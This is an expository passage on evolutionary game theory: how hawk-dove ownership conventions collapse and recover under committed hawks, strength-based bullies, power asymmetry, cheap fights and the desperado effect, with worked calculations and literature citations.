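Experiments have found a similar tipping point. According to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people in ten groups to play a repeated online game in which each group could settle on a shared name. They then added computer players, making up 15% to 35% of a group, who insisted on a different name. In every group where these players made up less than 25%, only a very small minority of participants switched.

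Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, compared the two kinds of game in the same set-up. They simulated 10,000 players who met at random and had no roles to guide them. After each round, one player compared payoffs with another and copied the other's action with a probability that rose with the difference in payoff. The simulations varied the share of players committed to cooperating from zero to one half.

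One of the games was the stag hunt, in which two hunters catch a stag only if both go after it, so each wants to match the other. Hardly anyone else cooperated until committed cooperators reached about 15% of the population, and above that share everyone did. In the hawk-dove game, where cooperating means playing dove, cooperation among the ordinary players instead fell slightly as committed cooperators were added.

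This difference arises because each additional cooperator in the stag hunt makes cooperation more attractive to the others, while each additional dove in hawk-dove makes hawk more attractive. With the running example's payoffs and no roles, a population settles with half its members playing dove. If a fifth of the population are committed doves, the ordinary players offset them by playing dove less often, since only three eighths of them need to play dove to reach that half.

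The 15% figure is specific to the payoffs and learning rule of that simulation. In Cardillo and Masuda's calculations for infinite populations, the critical mass in one stag hunt fell from about 40 committed players per 100 ordinary ones to about 8 when learners paid less attention to payoffs. Cardillo and Masuda found no critical mass when learners were very sensitive to payoffs.

Their result for hawk-dove also depends on the learning rule. Masuda had earlier found that committed cooperators could raise cooperation in hawk-dove well above its usual level. In that model, players partly copy whoever is common, including the committed players, regardless of payoff. For the same kind of model, *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots* (2013) gives a formula for when full cooperation comes quickly. With payoffs of 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 that count for only a tenth of a player's reproductive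 success, slightly more than five committed cooperators per 100 ordinary players are enough. Under some learning rules, committed hawks could similarly lead others to play hawk because players copy common behavior, not because hawks earn more than followers.

### When the supply of hawks is fixed instead of their share

Whether a collapse can be reversed also depends on what keeps hawks in the population. Suppose no one is committed for life, but newly arriving hawks replace a small fraction u of the population per unit of time. Everyone, including the arrivals, then changes strategy according to payoff. An original calculation with the running payoffs shows that a collapse can then persist after its cause is gone.

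While everyone else follows the convention, hawks earn 0.2 less than followers. This loss balances an inflow of hawks at rate u when the hawk share is 5u. An inflow of 0.02 therefore keeps the hawk share at 10%, which the convention easily survives. The inflow has to exceed 0.1 to push the hawk share above one half, where doves start to spread.

After the collapse, hawks compete with doves. Hawks earn less than doves only when they make up more than half the population, so selection no longer pushes their share below one half, and any inflow of hawks keeps it above that level. At an inflow of 0.02, hawks make up about 55% of a population of hawks and doves, and a rare follower would earn less than a dove. An established convention therefore persists at this inflow, but a few followers cannot restore it once it has collapsed.

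The number of hawks at the time of collapse is therefore not enough to tell whether a convention would recover. Removing enough hawks restores the convention if they are a fixed group of people who always fight, but if hawks keep arriving and the others adjust to them, reducing the inflow to its earlier level may change little.

### Recovery from a mixture of hawks and doves

Recovery can be slow even after the inflow stops or some committed hawks leave, if the remaining individuals are free to become hawks. When there are too few hawks and many doves, a follower exploits doves only in the aggressive role, while a hawk exploits them in both roles. As long as followers are scarce, a hawk's advantage over doves is therefore twice a follower's, so the hawk share tends to return close to p* before followers can spread.

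Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, studied whether, in a finite population without roles, such a mixture is likely to consist of pure types or of individuals who randomise. Their model contains hawks, doves and randomisers, who play hawk with probability p*. C is twice V, so p* is one half. The replicator dynamics favours no particular composition as long as half of all actions are hawk. In a finite population, however, chance gradually shifts the composition until the randomisers have either taken over or died out.

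If the three types start in equal numbers, the formula from Nunn and colleagues gives the randomisers a probability of about 0.51 of taking over, and this does not approach one as the population grows. Otherwise, hawks and doves remain and coexist for a time that increases exponentially with population size. A collapsed convention could therefore leave either randomisers or a mixture of hawks and doves. If new types occasionally appear, a single randomiser has a small chance of taking over the mixture, but a population of randomisers is far less likely to give way to hawks and doves. Nunn and colleagues therefore expect randomisers to dominate in the long run if no other strategies are possible.

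For the convention's return, the composition makes little difference. Let m be the share of followers, and suppose that they have replaced equal numbers of hawks and doves. Hawks then make up p* − m/2 of the population, and putting this into the formula for the follower's lead gives

S × m/4.

With the running payoffs, this lead is 0.2m, and a follower has the same lead over randomisers. Followers gain only when they meet each other, which rarely happens while they are few. If they make up 1% of the population, their lead is 0.002.

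Their numbers therefore grow extremely slowly at first. The next table compares this recovery with one in which 40% of the population are committed hawks and everyone else can only follow the convention or play dove.

| Followers at the start | Time to reach half, from an even mixture of hawks and doves | Time to reach half of the non-hawks, with hawks fixed at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 510 | about 115 |
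| 0.1% | about 5,000 | about 170 |

The starting percentage is a share of the whole population in the second column and of the non-hawks in the third. Starting with a tenth as many followers makes the recovery in the second column about ten times as long, but the one in the third only 50% longer. In a small population, chance could easily eliminate the followers before their lead became noticeable.

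The opposite convention may come back instead. If a share m of the population follow the old convention and a share g follow its opposite, the old convention's followers have a lead of S(m − g)/4 over the mixture, and the opposite convention's followers have a lead of S(g − m)/4. The larger group grows at the expense of the smaller, and neither convention gains an advantage from having been in force before.

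Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989), in *The Dynamics of Asymmetric Games*, proved a more general result for games with two roles and two actions in each. One example, based on studies of spiders, is a contest over territory that may be worth more to one party than to the other. When both conventions are stable, a surface divides the possible populations into two regions. Almost all populations in one region end up with the ownership convention, and almost all in the other end up with its opposite. In the symmetric game used here, the surface is where m equals g. After a collapse both numbers may be close to zero, so a few chance births or conversions can decide which convention returns.

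Herrmann and Skyrms's simulations show how slow and unpredictable this process can be when the number of possible conventions is unlimited. They model a population as an urn of coloured balls, where each ball is an individual and each colour is a strategy. The urn starts with one unconditional hawk, one unconditional dove and two special balls that introduce new strategies. Every individual has many visible traits, such as thumb length or brightness of plumage, with values assigned at random. An individual with a new strategy plays hawk if one particular trait is larger than its opponent's and dove otherwise, or the reverse.

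In each round, the model draws one ball. If the ball is special, a new strategy enters the population. Otherwise, the model picks 1% of the population, but at least two individuals, and pairs them to play hawk-dove with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. It then adds new individuals with the same strategies in proportion to the payoffs. Nobody dies, so the population only grows.

A new convention has trouble starting here for the same reason as before, and rival new conventions make it harder. Its followers earn 2 when they meet each other, but only 1.5 against followers of a convention based on another trait and 1 against those who use the same trait the opposite way.

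Herrmann and Skyrms ran 500 simulations at each of six lengths. They counted a convention as dominant if a single conditional strategy made up more than 75% of the population at the end. After 100 rounds, a convention was dominant in 5.6% of runs, while hawks and doves together made up more than 75% of the population in more than half. After 600 rounds, a convention was dominant in 26.2% of runs. The proportion was still rising, but limits on computing power prevented longer simulations.

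In a separate set of 300 runs of 400 rounds each, 40.6% of the conventions that became dominant appeared second or later, and 21.2% appeared third or later. Herrmann and Skyrms suggest treating the order of invention as a ranking of how noticeable the traits are. On that reading, the most noticeable trait is the most likely basis for a convention, but populations often settle on another.

These runs simulate how a first convention forms, not how an old one recovers, though a collapse can also leave about equal numbers of hawks and doves when p* is one half. The percentages depend on the design, in which nobody dies. Early hawks and doves therefore stay in the urn forever, and a late invention has to outgrow them instead of replacing them. Herrmann and Skyrms suggest testing a version with deaths. A population recovering from a collapse might also have surviving followers who still agree on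 what the old roles required, which would give the old convention a head start that no invention in the urn has.

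## Bullies: when strength makes breaking the convention pay

Unconditional hawks who are no stronger than anyone else earn less than followers of the convention, so they become rarer unless something outside the game keeps adding more. Differences in strength can produce unconditional hawks without any outside source. An individual who wins most fights may earn more by fighting in both roles than by giving way half the time, and will then keep fighting for as long as the strength lasts.

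Foley and colleagues built this into their model by ranking N individuals from 1, the strongest, to N, the weakest. When two hawks meet, the stronger always wins and gets f, however close the two are in rank, while the weaker gets 0. The other payoffs stay at 1, 0.6 and 0.4. In the version that matters here, individuals meet at random and know whether they are host or visitor, but not how strong the opponent is. (Other versions let them choose whom to visit, or gain and lose rank.)

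The power asymmetry, f, is the winner's net payoff from a fight. At f = 1 the winner loses nothing by fighting and does as well as a hawk who meets a dove. At f = 0.3 fighting is so damaging that even a certain winner would do better to give way for a payoff of 0.4. Rank affects payoffs only when both parties play hawk.

### Who becomes a bully

An individual of rank i is stronger than N − i of the other N − 1 individuals, so the chance of outranking a random opponent is

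R = 1 − (i − 1)/(N − 1).

In a group of 20, this is 1 for the strongest, 13/19 or 0.68 for rank 7, and 0 for the weakest.

Consider a player in the yielding role while everyone else follows the convention. Every opponent plays hawk. Giving way earns dh. Fighting earns f if the opponent is weaker, which has probability R, and 0 otherwise, so on average it earns R × f. Fighting is therefore at least as good as giving way when

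R × f ≥ dh.

Foley and colleagues call an individual who meets this condition a bully. A bully also has no reason to play dove in the aggressive role. Hawk does better than dove against opponents who give way, whatever their rank. For a bully, hawk also does better when every opponent fights, so a bully should prefer it however likely opponents are to fight. This assumes that weak and strong opponents are equally likely to fight, which becomes important once the convention has gone.

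Putting the formula for R into the condition and solving for i gives the last rank that bullies:

i ≤ (1 − dh/f)(N − 1) + 1.

With N = 20, dh = 0.4 and f = 0.6, the right-hand side is 19/3 + 1, or 7.33, so ranks 1 to 7 are bullies. Fighting in the yielding role has an expected payoff of 0.411 at rank 7, slightly more than the 0.4 from giving way, but only 0.379 at rank 8.

| Power asymmetry f | Bullies among 20 | Share of bullies among a non-bully's opponents | Non-bully's gain from claiming |
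|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| 0.76 | 10 | 0.53 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.63 | −0.11 |

(At f = 0.4 the strongest individual is exactly indifferent in the yielding role, as rank 10 is at f = 0.76. The table follows Foley and colleagues in counting both as bullies.)

The last column shows the gain from fighting in the aggressive role, calculated with the earlier formula, 0.8(0.5 − x), with bullies as the unconditional hawks.

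### Two transitions

The first transition comes at f = dh, when the strongest individual stops giving way. No other payoff affects this threshold, and population size doesn't either, because somebody always has an R of 1. The convention survives this transition. At f = 0.5, for example, even the weakest of the 20 individuals should still play hawk in the aggressive role. That individual would lose every fight, but only four of its 19 possible opponents fight. The other 15 give way, so hawk earns 0.79 and dove 0.56.

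The second transition comes when bullies are so common that claiming no longer benefits anyone else. In the group of 20, this takes at least ten bullies, and rank 10 becomes a bully at f = 0.76. The worked example in the supplement to Foley and colleagues uses the same figure.

In a large population, the formula for the last bullying rank makes the share of bullies 1 − dh/f. A short calculation then locates the second transition for any payoffs with hh = 0. The share of bullies reaches the hawk threshold p* when

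f = dh + (hd − dd).

With the running payoffs, the second transition comes at f = 0.8, slightly above the small group's 0.76. The distance between the two transitions is hd − dd, the amount a player gains by claiming from someone who gives way. If doves shared more efficiently, so that dd were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the first bully would still appear at f = 0.4, but the convention would collapse at f = 0.5, when only a fifth of the population were bullies. The second transition always falls below f = hd because dd is larger than dh. So in a large population with these rules, sufficiently unequal strength can always end the convention.

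### Whom the weaker individuals actually fight

Foley and colleagues give a more general formula for the second transition. It says that an individual should give up claiming when the chance of meeting a hawk exceeds

(hd − dd) / (hd − dd + dh − R × f),

where R is again the overall chance of outranking an opponent. On this formula, stronger individuals tolerate more hawks, because they can expect to win some of the resulting fights. The claim sounds reasonable but, on an original rechecking of the derivation, it is mistaken for exactly the people it is meant to describe.

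This is because the derivation multiplies R by the chance that the opponent plays hawk, so R should be the chance of outranking an opponent who fights. In the aggressive role, the only opponents who fight are the bullies, and every bully outranks every non-bully. Rank 11 is stronger than nine of the other 19 individuals, but those nine give way, and the ten who fight are all stronger. The relevant R is therefore 0 for every non-bully, from rank 11 to rank 20, and the formula gives them all the same threshold, 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

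The published and corrected versions of the formula give very different results. At f = 0.76, the published formula gives rank 11 a threshold of 0.91 and rank 15 a threshold of 0.67. The ten bullies make up 0.53 of each non-bully's possible opponents, so under this formula only the weakest individual would strictly prefer to give up claiming, and rank 19 would be exactly indifferent. Under the corrected version, all ten non-bullies give up together. At f = 1, under the published formula, ranks 13 to 16 would go on claiming while ranks 17 to 20 stopped.

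This does not undermine the bully condition, because an individual in the yielding role faces hawk from followers and bullies alike, so the overall chance of outranking an opponent is the right one to use. It also doesn't alter the figure of 0.76, since the supplement's example compares the share of bullies with 0.5. But it does change how the convention is expected to collapse. Under the published formula, individuals would abandon it a few at a time as f rose, starting with the lowest ranks. If all non-bullies have the same threshold, followers of every rank should abandon it at nearly the same f.

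### The simulations

Each simulated population had 20 members. In each round, every individual visited another at random, and both chose hawk or dove based on what they had learned from the payoffs of their earlier choices in the same role. Foley and colleagues ran each simulation for one million rounds and averaged the results over 200 runs with different random seeds.

When f was below 0.4, everyone settled on a single convention, and the ownership and guest conventions emerged equally often. From 0.4 upwards, the strongest individuals began to play hawk in both roles, while most of the others, including the very weakest, kept to a convention. Foley and colleagues explain that under the guest convention, middle-ranked hosts learn to give way because strong visitors fight them, which leaves many hosts who also give way to the weakest visitors. The convention broke near f = 0.7, slightly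 before the calculated 0.76. Above that point, the stronger half of the population played hawk in both roles and the weaker half played dove in both.

The last result favours a common threshold, because if individuals further up the bottom half had tolerated many more hawks, some of them should have kept claiming at high values of f.

At f = 1, 12 individuals meet the bully condition, yet only the top half ended up as hawks. The difference arises because the condition assumes that weak and strong opponents are equally likely to fight. This is true while the convention is intact, since an individual in the yielding role faces opponents who all fight, but it is no longer true after a collapse. Suppose ranks 1 to 12 all played hawk and the rest all played dove. Rank 12 would win any fight with the eight weaker individuals, but they give way, and the 11 who do fight are stronger. Rank 12 would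 therefore earn only 0.42 as a hawk, compared with 0.48 as a dove. Once rank 12 switches to dove, rank 11 would earn 0.47 as a hawk and 0.49 as a dove, so it switches too. Rank 10 does better as a hawk, so the population settles at ten hawks and ten doves.

The figure of one half comes from the payoffs in this example, which make p* equal to one half. If dd were 0.8 and the other payoffs stayed the same, p* would be one third, and in a large population about the top third should become hawks.

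### What bullies cost, and whom

Foley and colleagues report that 31% of interactions were fights when individuals met at random. Their welfare comparison uses f = 0.6, so this figure describes a convention that is strained but has not collapsed. Counting bullies gives a rough check. As with committed hawks, a fight breaks out under an intact convention whenever the individual in the yielding role is a bully. Seven bullies out of 20 would therefore produce fights in 35% of contests, and six in 30%. Rank 7 gains only about 0.01 by fighting in the yielding role, so some runs may well have had just six consistent bullies.

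The same count shows who gains. If all 20 followed the convention, each would earn 0.7. With seven bullies at f = 0.6:

| Rank | Average payoff per contest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.55 |
| 8 to 20 | 0.52 |

Only the two strongest earn more than they would if nobody bullied. Ranks 3 to 7 earn less, but none of them would earn more by returning to the convention alone, because the others would still fight. The strongest individual would earn 0.8 as the only bully, but loses some of that to the other six, who resist in both roles. In the simulations at this value of f, bullies also earned more than the individuals who kept to the convention, all of whom earned the same.

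The arithmetic predicts the population's average payoff less well. The predicted average falls to about 0.54 near f = 0.7, just before the predicted collapse, and recovers to about 0.60 once the population has split into hawks and doves. Fights should drop from 45% of contests to 24%, much as they do when committed hawks cause the collapse. In the simulations, however, the total payoff was lowest at f = 0.5 and then rose slightly. Foley and colleagues attribute the rise to the growing value of winning a fight, but neither this nor the number of bullies explains why the payoff was lowest so early.

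### Why reducing f may not bring the convention back

Suppose a population has already split into ten hawks and ten doves, and winning a fight then becomes less rewarding, so that f falls from 0.8 to 0.5. An intact convention would have only four bullies at f = 0.5 and would easily hold, so one might expect ranks 5 to 10 to return to it.

Under the convention, individuals gave way in the yielding role because every opponent there fought. Now ten of rank 10's 19 possible opponents are doves, who give way in either role, so rank 10 earns 0.53 as a hawk and 0.51 as a dove. Rank 11 faces ten hawks and nine doves, and earns 0.49 as a dove and 0.47 as a hawk. Nobody gains by changing alone. Neither comparison depends on f, so the split is an equilibrium even at f = 0, where strength has no effect.

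On this account, strength eliminates the convention but is not needed to sustain the split into hawks and doves that replaces it, so such a split is poor evidence that the population's members now differ greatly in strength. The simulations do not test this, because every individual in them began with equal chances of playing hawk and dove. The margins are also only 0.02, so occasional mistakes might unsettle the split in practice. Still, the result resembles the earlier case of newly arriving hawks, where an established convention survives an inflow that would prevent a collapsed one from recovering.

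### If both parties can see who is stronger

The results so far depend on ranks being hidden. If the 20 individuals could see each other's ranks, f = 0.5 would be enough for all but the weakest to break an ownership convention some of the time, because an intruder who met a weaker owner would earn 0.5 by fighting and 0.4 by giving way. When ranks are hidden, only four challenge anyone, because individuals in the middle have to allow for the chance that the owner is stronger.

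If strength were visible, contests after the breakdown would also go to the stronger party without a fight, because an owner who recognises a stronger intruder does better to give way, for 0.4, than to fight and get nothing. When strength is hidden, bullies fight owners who would have given way had they known the intruder was stronger. With visible strength, the average payoff would be 0.7, as under either original convention, but individual averages would range from 1 for the strongest to 0.4 for the weakest.

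Biologists had studied contests between visibly unequal opponents long before. Maynard Smith and Parker noted that when both parties are fully informed, a convention can make either role the winner, even if the opponents differ in size. The biologist Peter Hammerstein analyzed such cases in *The role of asymmetries in animal contests* (1979), a working paper published in a journal two years later. His contestants differed in size, which affects fighting, and in ownership, which does not. In his analysis, ownership should settle the contest when the harm from fighting is large compared with what the winner gains.

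How much strength it takes to override ownership is clearest in an extension of his model. Matsumura and Kobayashi (1998), in *A game model for dominance relations among group-living animals*, let the stronger party win only with some probability. In the classic game, a challenger who wins with probability y expects yV − (1 − y)C from a fight and gets nothing by retreating. Challenging an owner who will fight therefore pays only if

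y > C/(V + C).

With V = 4 and C = 10, a challenger gains by breaking the convention only if its chance of winning the fight exceeds 71%. An ownership convention can therefore hold between two individuals even if the intruder would win seven fights out of ten, because the three losses would take away 30 and the seven wins would add only 28. Whatever label the convention uses, a rule and its opposite are both stable as long as neither party's chance of winning exceeds 71%, even if one of those rules gives the resource to the weaker party.

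Matsumura and Kobayashi describe how ageing could cause this. A dominant animal slowly weakens until it would lose more fights than it won, but its rival still gives way because the likely gain does not justify the risk of injury. If the dominant animal weakens much further, challenging it becomes worthwhile and the relationship must change. They add that when both rules are stable, the one that favours the stronger party better withstands a sizeable number of deviants.

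The model of Foley and colleagues has no such buffer between a given pair, because the stronger individual always wins. The only uncertainty is about whom an individual will meet. This makes f hard to apply to real contests, where a strong animal may lose and a winner may be hurt. Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019) separate these elements in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*. Their resource is worth 1, the winner and loser of a fight have separate costs, and the chance of winning depends on both animals' fighting ability. If the winner's cost is 0.2 and the loser's is 1.5, fighting is worth more than retreating when the chance of winning is above 1.5/2.3, or 65%. Without any cost to the winner, the threshold would be 60%. Bullying can therefore be worthwhile for only one of two animals with the same chance of winning, if their costs differ.

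In most real contests, strength is probably only partly visible, because opponents learn about each other as they compete. *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, a 1981 paper in *Animal Behaviour*, analysed the case in which opponents can get this information only through the contest itself, at a cost. Selection then favours short contests if costs are high relative to the value of the resource, if each round reveals a lot about fighting ability, and if the opponents differ greatly in that ability. The last condition suggests that the strongest bullies might need to fight very little, because a weaker opponent would soon discover their strength and leave.

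### Power without fighting

Besides the ability to win fights, power can mean control over how much a partner benefits. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition to study the snowdrift game, in which two people need a job done, such as clearing a blocked road. Each would like the other to do all the work, but would rather do it alone than leave it undone. This is a hawk-dove game in which refusing to work is hawk and working is dove. If the finished job is worth 1 to each person and doing all the work subtracts 0.8 from the payoff, a person gets 1 by refusing while the other works, 0.6 if they share the work equally, 0.2 by working alone, and 0 if both refuse.

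Unequal power changes what the finished job is worth to each individual. In a pair with asymmetry α, the high-power individual provides a benefit of 1 + α to the partner and receives only 1 − α in return. With α = 0.5, a finished job is worth 0.5 to the powerful party and 1.5 to the weaker one. In a single encounter, the powerful party would therefore lose 0.3 by working alone but nothing by leaving the job undone. Refusing is then its better choice whatever the partner does, which is what defines a bully. With the other values unchanged, this is true whenever α exceeds 0.2. The weaker party still gains 0.7 by doing all the work, so it has good reason to give in.

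In this model, a powerful individual stops cooperating because it has little to gain from the outcome. In the ranked model, it does so because a fight poses little risk to it. In both cases, the weaker party's best reply to a hawk is still to play dove.

Colnaghi and colleagues were mainly interested in whether repeated encounters could restrain the powerful. Their individuals either always refuse to work or play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last action. After each round the same pair meets again with probability w. Where power is a fixed trait, mutual cooperation is stable only if

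w > c / ((1 − α)b),

where b is the benefit of the finished job under equal power and c is half the cost of the work. With b = 1 and c = 0.4, equals need a probability of more than 0.4. At α = 0.5 the requirement doubles to 0.8, and from α = 0.6 no probability is high enough. This is the powerful party's condition. The weaker party's is much easier to satisfy, at 0.27 for α = 0.5, so as power becomes more unequal the strong stop cooperating while the weak would still gladly continue.

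They also considered populations in which anyone may be more powerful than their partner in one encounter and less powerful in the next, and can tell which. Eight strategies competed, each specifying whether to play tit-for-tat or always refuse to cooperate with equals, with more powerful partners and with less powerful ones. The strategy that plays tit-for-tat with equals and more powerful partners, but exploits less powerful ones by always refusing, was evolutionarily stable in the snowdrift game when power was unequal enough. In finite populations, it outcompeted both playing tit-for-tat with everyone and always refusing, provided pairs were unlikely to meet again. In the prisoner's dilemma, where refusing is always best in a single round, strategies that took account of power almost never did better than those that ignored it.

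This successful strategy uses power as the role that decides who gives way, much as the stronger animal takes the resource when both can see which is stronger. But the arrangement doesn't last long within a pair, because the weaker party plays tit-for-tat. After being exploited for one round, the weaker party also stops working, and the job goes undone from then on. This loss grows with the number of rounds, which helps explain why cooperation regardless of power took over as repeated meetings became more likely.

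## Other reasons a convention stops paying: cheap fights, nothing to lose, unclear roles

A bully does better by fighting than by giving way even when every opponent fights. An individual can be in this position because it is very strong, because fights do little harm, or because it has no prospects if it gives way. A convention can also fail when nobody wants to break it, because the parties disagree about who holds which role. Contestants here are equally strong unless a different chance of winning is mentioned.

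### Cheap fights

In the classic game, an intruder facing a hawk gets 0 by giving way and (V − C)/2 by fighting. As C falls towards V, owners tolerate more unconditional hawks, but intruders tolerate fewer unconditional doves before they start to fight. With V = 4:

| Injury cost C | Share of hawks at which owners stop claiming | Share of doves at which intruders stop giving way | Intruder's gain from giving way to a hawk |
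|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 60% | 3 |
| 5 | 80% | 20% | 0.5 |
| 4.2 | 95% | 5% | 0.1 |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | never | intruders always fight | −0.5 |

In the last row, the convention fails even if the population starts with no unconditional hawks. An intruder gains 0.5 by fighting an owner, so every intruder fights, and everyone becomes an unconditional hawk. Each player then averages 0.5 per contest instead of the 2 they would average under the convention, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

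When V = C, an intruder facing an owner that is certain to play hawk does equally well by fighting or retreating. If even a few owners play dove, fighting is the better choice. *A belief-based evolutionarily stable strategy* (2014) gives the same boundary for always playing hawk, which is evolutionarily stable if V exceeds C because a hawk then does better against hawks than a dove does.

This conclusion assumes strangers who meet once. *Evolution of Cooperation*, which combines kinship and repeated meetings in one model, finds that restraint can persist even when the harm from losing a fight is less than the value of the resource. In the notation used here, tit-for-tat is stable if the chance that a pair will meet again exceeds V/(V + C). With V = 4 and C = 3, that is 57%. Kinship alone can sustain peaceful sharing if relatedness exceeds the same figure, which is higher than the relatedness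 of full siblings (50%).

The reasoning behind those results for equal sharing also applies to conventions. Suppose two neighbours swap roles at random between meetings, and any breach of the ownership convention leads them to fight at every later meeting. With the same payoffs, an intruder who breaks the convention gains 0.5 once and then loses 1.5 per meeting, since each neighbour averages 0.5 instead of 2. Following the convention is therefore worthwhile if the chance of meeting again exceeds 1 − C/V, which is 25% here. The convention is easier to sustain than sharing because an intruder gains only 0.5 by breaking it, while a hawk gains 2 by taking a dove's half. But this works only if both neighbours are sometimes the owner, because one who was always the intruder would get nothing by following the convention and would have no future benefit to lose by fighting.

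*The promotion of cooperation by the poor in dynamic chicken games* models players for whom the worth of a gain or loss depends on how much they already have. Dove can then be the better action for poor players even when V is at least as large as C. Suppose, for illustration, that winning a fight adds 4 to a player's wealth, losing takes away 3, and players care about proportional changes. A player with 6 could go up to 10 or down to 3. One gain and one loss in those proportions would turn 6 into 5, so this player should avoid the fight. The same calculation turns 24 into 24.5, so a player with 24 should fight. The break-even wealth is 12. As fights become less costly, the poor may therefore keep giving way after the rich have stopped.

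### Nothing to lose

The biologist Alan Grafen thought that the success of a convention could leave intruders with little to lose by fighting. *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* (Grafen, 1987) measures V and C in expected future offspring. V is what an animal gains by winning instead of retreating, and C is what it loses by being beaten instead of retreating. Where everyone respects ownership, a winner can expect to keep its territory for a long time, so V is large. An intruder that retreats will breed only if it finds a vacant territory. If vacancies are rare, it can expect almost no offspring, so C is small even if losing the fight means certain death.

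Suppose an owner can expect 10 more offspring, and an intruder that never fights has a chance k of ever finding a vacancy. An intruder that retreats can then expect 10 × k offspring. One that fights an equally strong owner can expect 5 if the loser always dies.

| Chance k of ever finding a vacancy | V | C | Worth of retreating | Worth of fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
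| 0.2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

If the loser of a fight dies with probability δ and can otherwise resume its search, an intruder does better by fighting whenever k, its chance of finding a vacancy, is below 1/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.2, it should fight if k is below about 83%.

Grafen called this the "desperado effect". It limits the earlier result that a permanent intruder can do no better than give way to an owner who fights. For a desperado, the payoff from giving way falls until it is barely above the payoff from losing a fight, so the desperado no longer has a reason to give way.

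Better fighting ability among owners doesn't help the convention much either. A challenger with a chance y of winning expects 10y from a fight to the death, so it should fight whenever y exceeds k. An intruder with a 5% chance of finding a vacancy should therefore fight even with a 10% chance of winning, whereas it needed a 71% chance under the earlier example's fixed payoffs.

The argument applies to any rule under which some individuals would lose for the rest of their lives. Grafen called such differences between contestants "divisive". Adult size is divisive if only winners breed, because the smallest adult will never be the larger contestant. Age is not divisive if the older animal wins, because young animals can win when they are older. A rule favouring the young would fail, because old animals would have no reason to avoid injury.

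Grafen gave three conditions under which respect for ownership fails: territories last for some time, animals need one to breed, and vacancies are rare. He noted that the speckled wood butterfly meets none of them. Males occupy patches of sunlight on the forest floor. These patches soon disappear while others form, and some breeding probably takes place elsewhere. Grafen concluded that ownership can settle only contests that are not very important to the animals. A male lion, for example, can leave a rival with one receptive female because there will be others.

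Owners seem to win most territorial disputes, but Grafen did not accept this as evidence against his view. An animal looking for a territory has to approach owners to find out whether a place is vacant or its occupant is weak. It leaves most owners alone and fights seriously only when it finds a suitable opponent. An observer would record many victories for owners, even though the intruder never respected ownership.

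The wealth model seems to point the other way, since its poorest players are the most cautious. The results differ because a poor player in that model still has some wealth and can be ruined, while a desperado that retreats has prospects hardly better than a loser's. *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (2016) used another game and reached a result closer to Grafen's. Its contestants were equally strong, and a strategy of leaving others' possessions alone but retaliating against theft was stable only if neither party held too much more than the other.

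### Letting the payoffs follow from behaviour

If respect for ownership changes V and C, fighting should change them too. Deaths in fights leave fewer animals competing for vacancies, which improves the prospects of those that wait. The classic model cannot represent this because it assigns the roles of owner and intruder at random and, as *Replicator dynamics for the game theoretic selection models based on state* (2019) points out, leaves out how individuals move between them.

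Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, built a model that includes these effects. Each owner produces one offspring per unit of time. Offspring start as "floaters", animals without a territory, which look for vacancies and come across occupied territories at a fixed rate. If only one party is willing to fight, it gets the territory. If neither is, each gets it half the time. If both are, they fight, each is equally likely to win, and the loser dies with probability δ. Owners and floaters also die from other causes at fixed rates. How often animals fight then determines the number of floaters and the wait for a vacancy.

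The condition for full respect is the same as the one just derived for a desperado. Suppose owners die at a rate of 0.5, so each lives for two units of time on average and leaves two offspring. If the population size is constant, one of those two must, on average, eventually own a territory, so k is one half. In general, if nobody challenges owners, k equals the owners' death rate. Full respect is therefore stable only if owners die at a rate above 1/(1 + δ), which is an original calculation from the model's equations. This agrees with Kokko and colleagues' finding that full respect requires high mortality among owners and dangerous fights.

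When full respect for ownership fails, the population does not necessarily end up fighting constantly. The next table, also an original calculation, assumes that owners and floaters die from other causes at a rate of 0.5 and that each floater inspects ten occupied territories per unit of time. Challenging is worthwhile when V/C is above 1.

| Loser's risk of death, δ | Share of encounters in which floaters challenge | Floaters per owner | Vacancies a floater finds per unit of time | V/C |
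|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.09 | 5.5 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.33 | 1.5 | 1.54 |

With δ = 0.5, a floater should challenge in a fully respectful population and wait in a population of constant fighters. Challenging and waiting do equally well when floaters challenge in a tenth of encounters. With δ = 0.1, too few animals die in fights to shorten the wait enough, so everyone fights. In Kokko and colleagues' own simulations with these values, a population that starts with constant fighting likewise moves to partial respect when δ = 0.5 and keeps fighting when δ = 0.1.

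Kokko and colleagues also found a gap in Grafen's argument. Desperation makes having a territory matter more, but it does so equally for an intruder and for an owner about to lose its territory, so it cannot by itself explain why they behave differently. In Kokko and colleagues' model, the two differ because only intruders can wait. As fighting becomes more common, waiting becomes a better option for floaters, while owners face fewer intruders and have a more valuable territory to defend. Owners always defend, because at the point of balance they neither gain nor lose by resisting a challenger but still gain by standing firm against floaters that do not want to fight.

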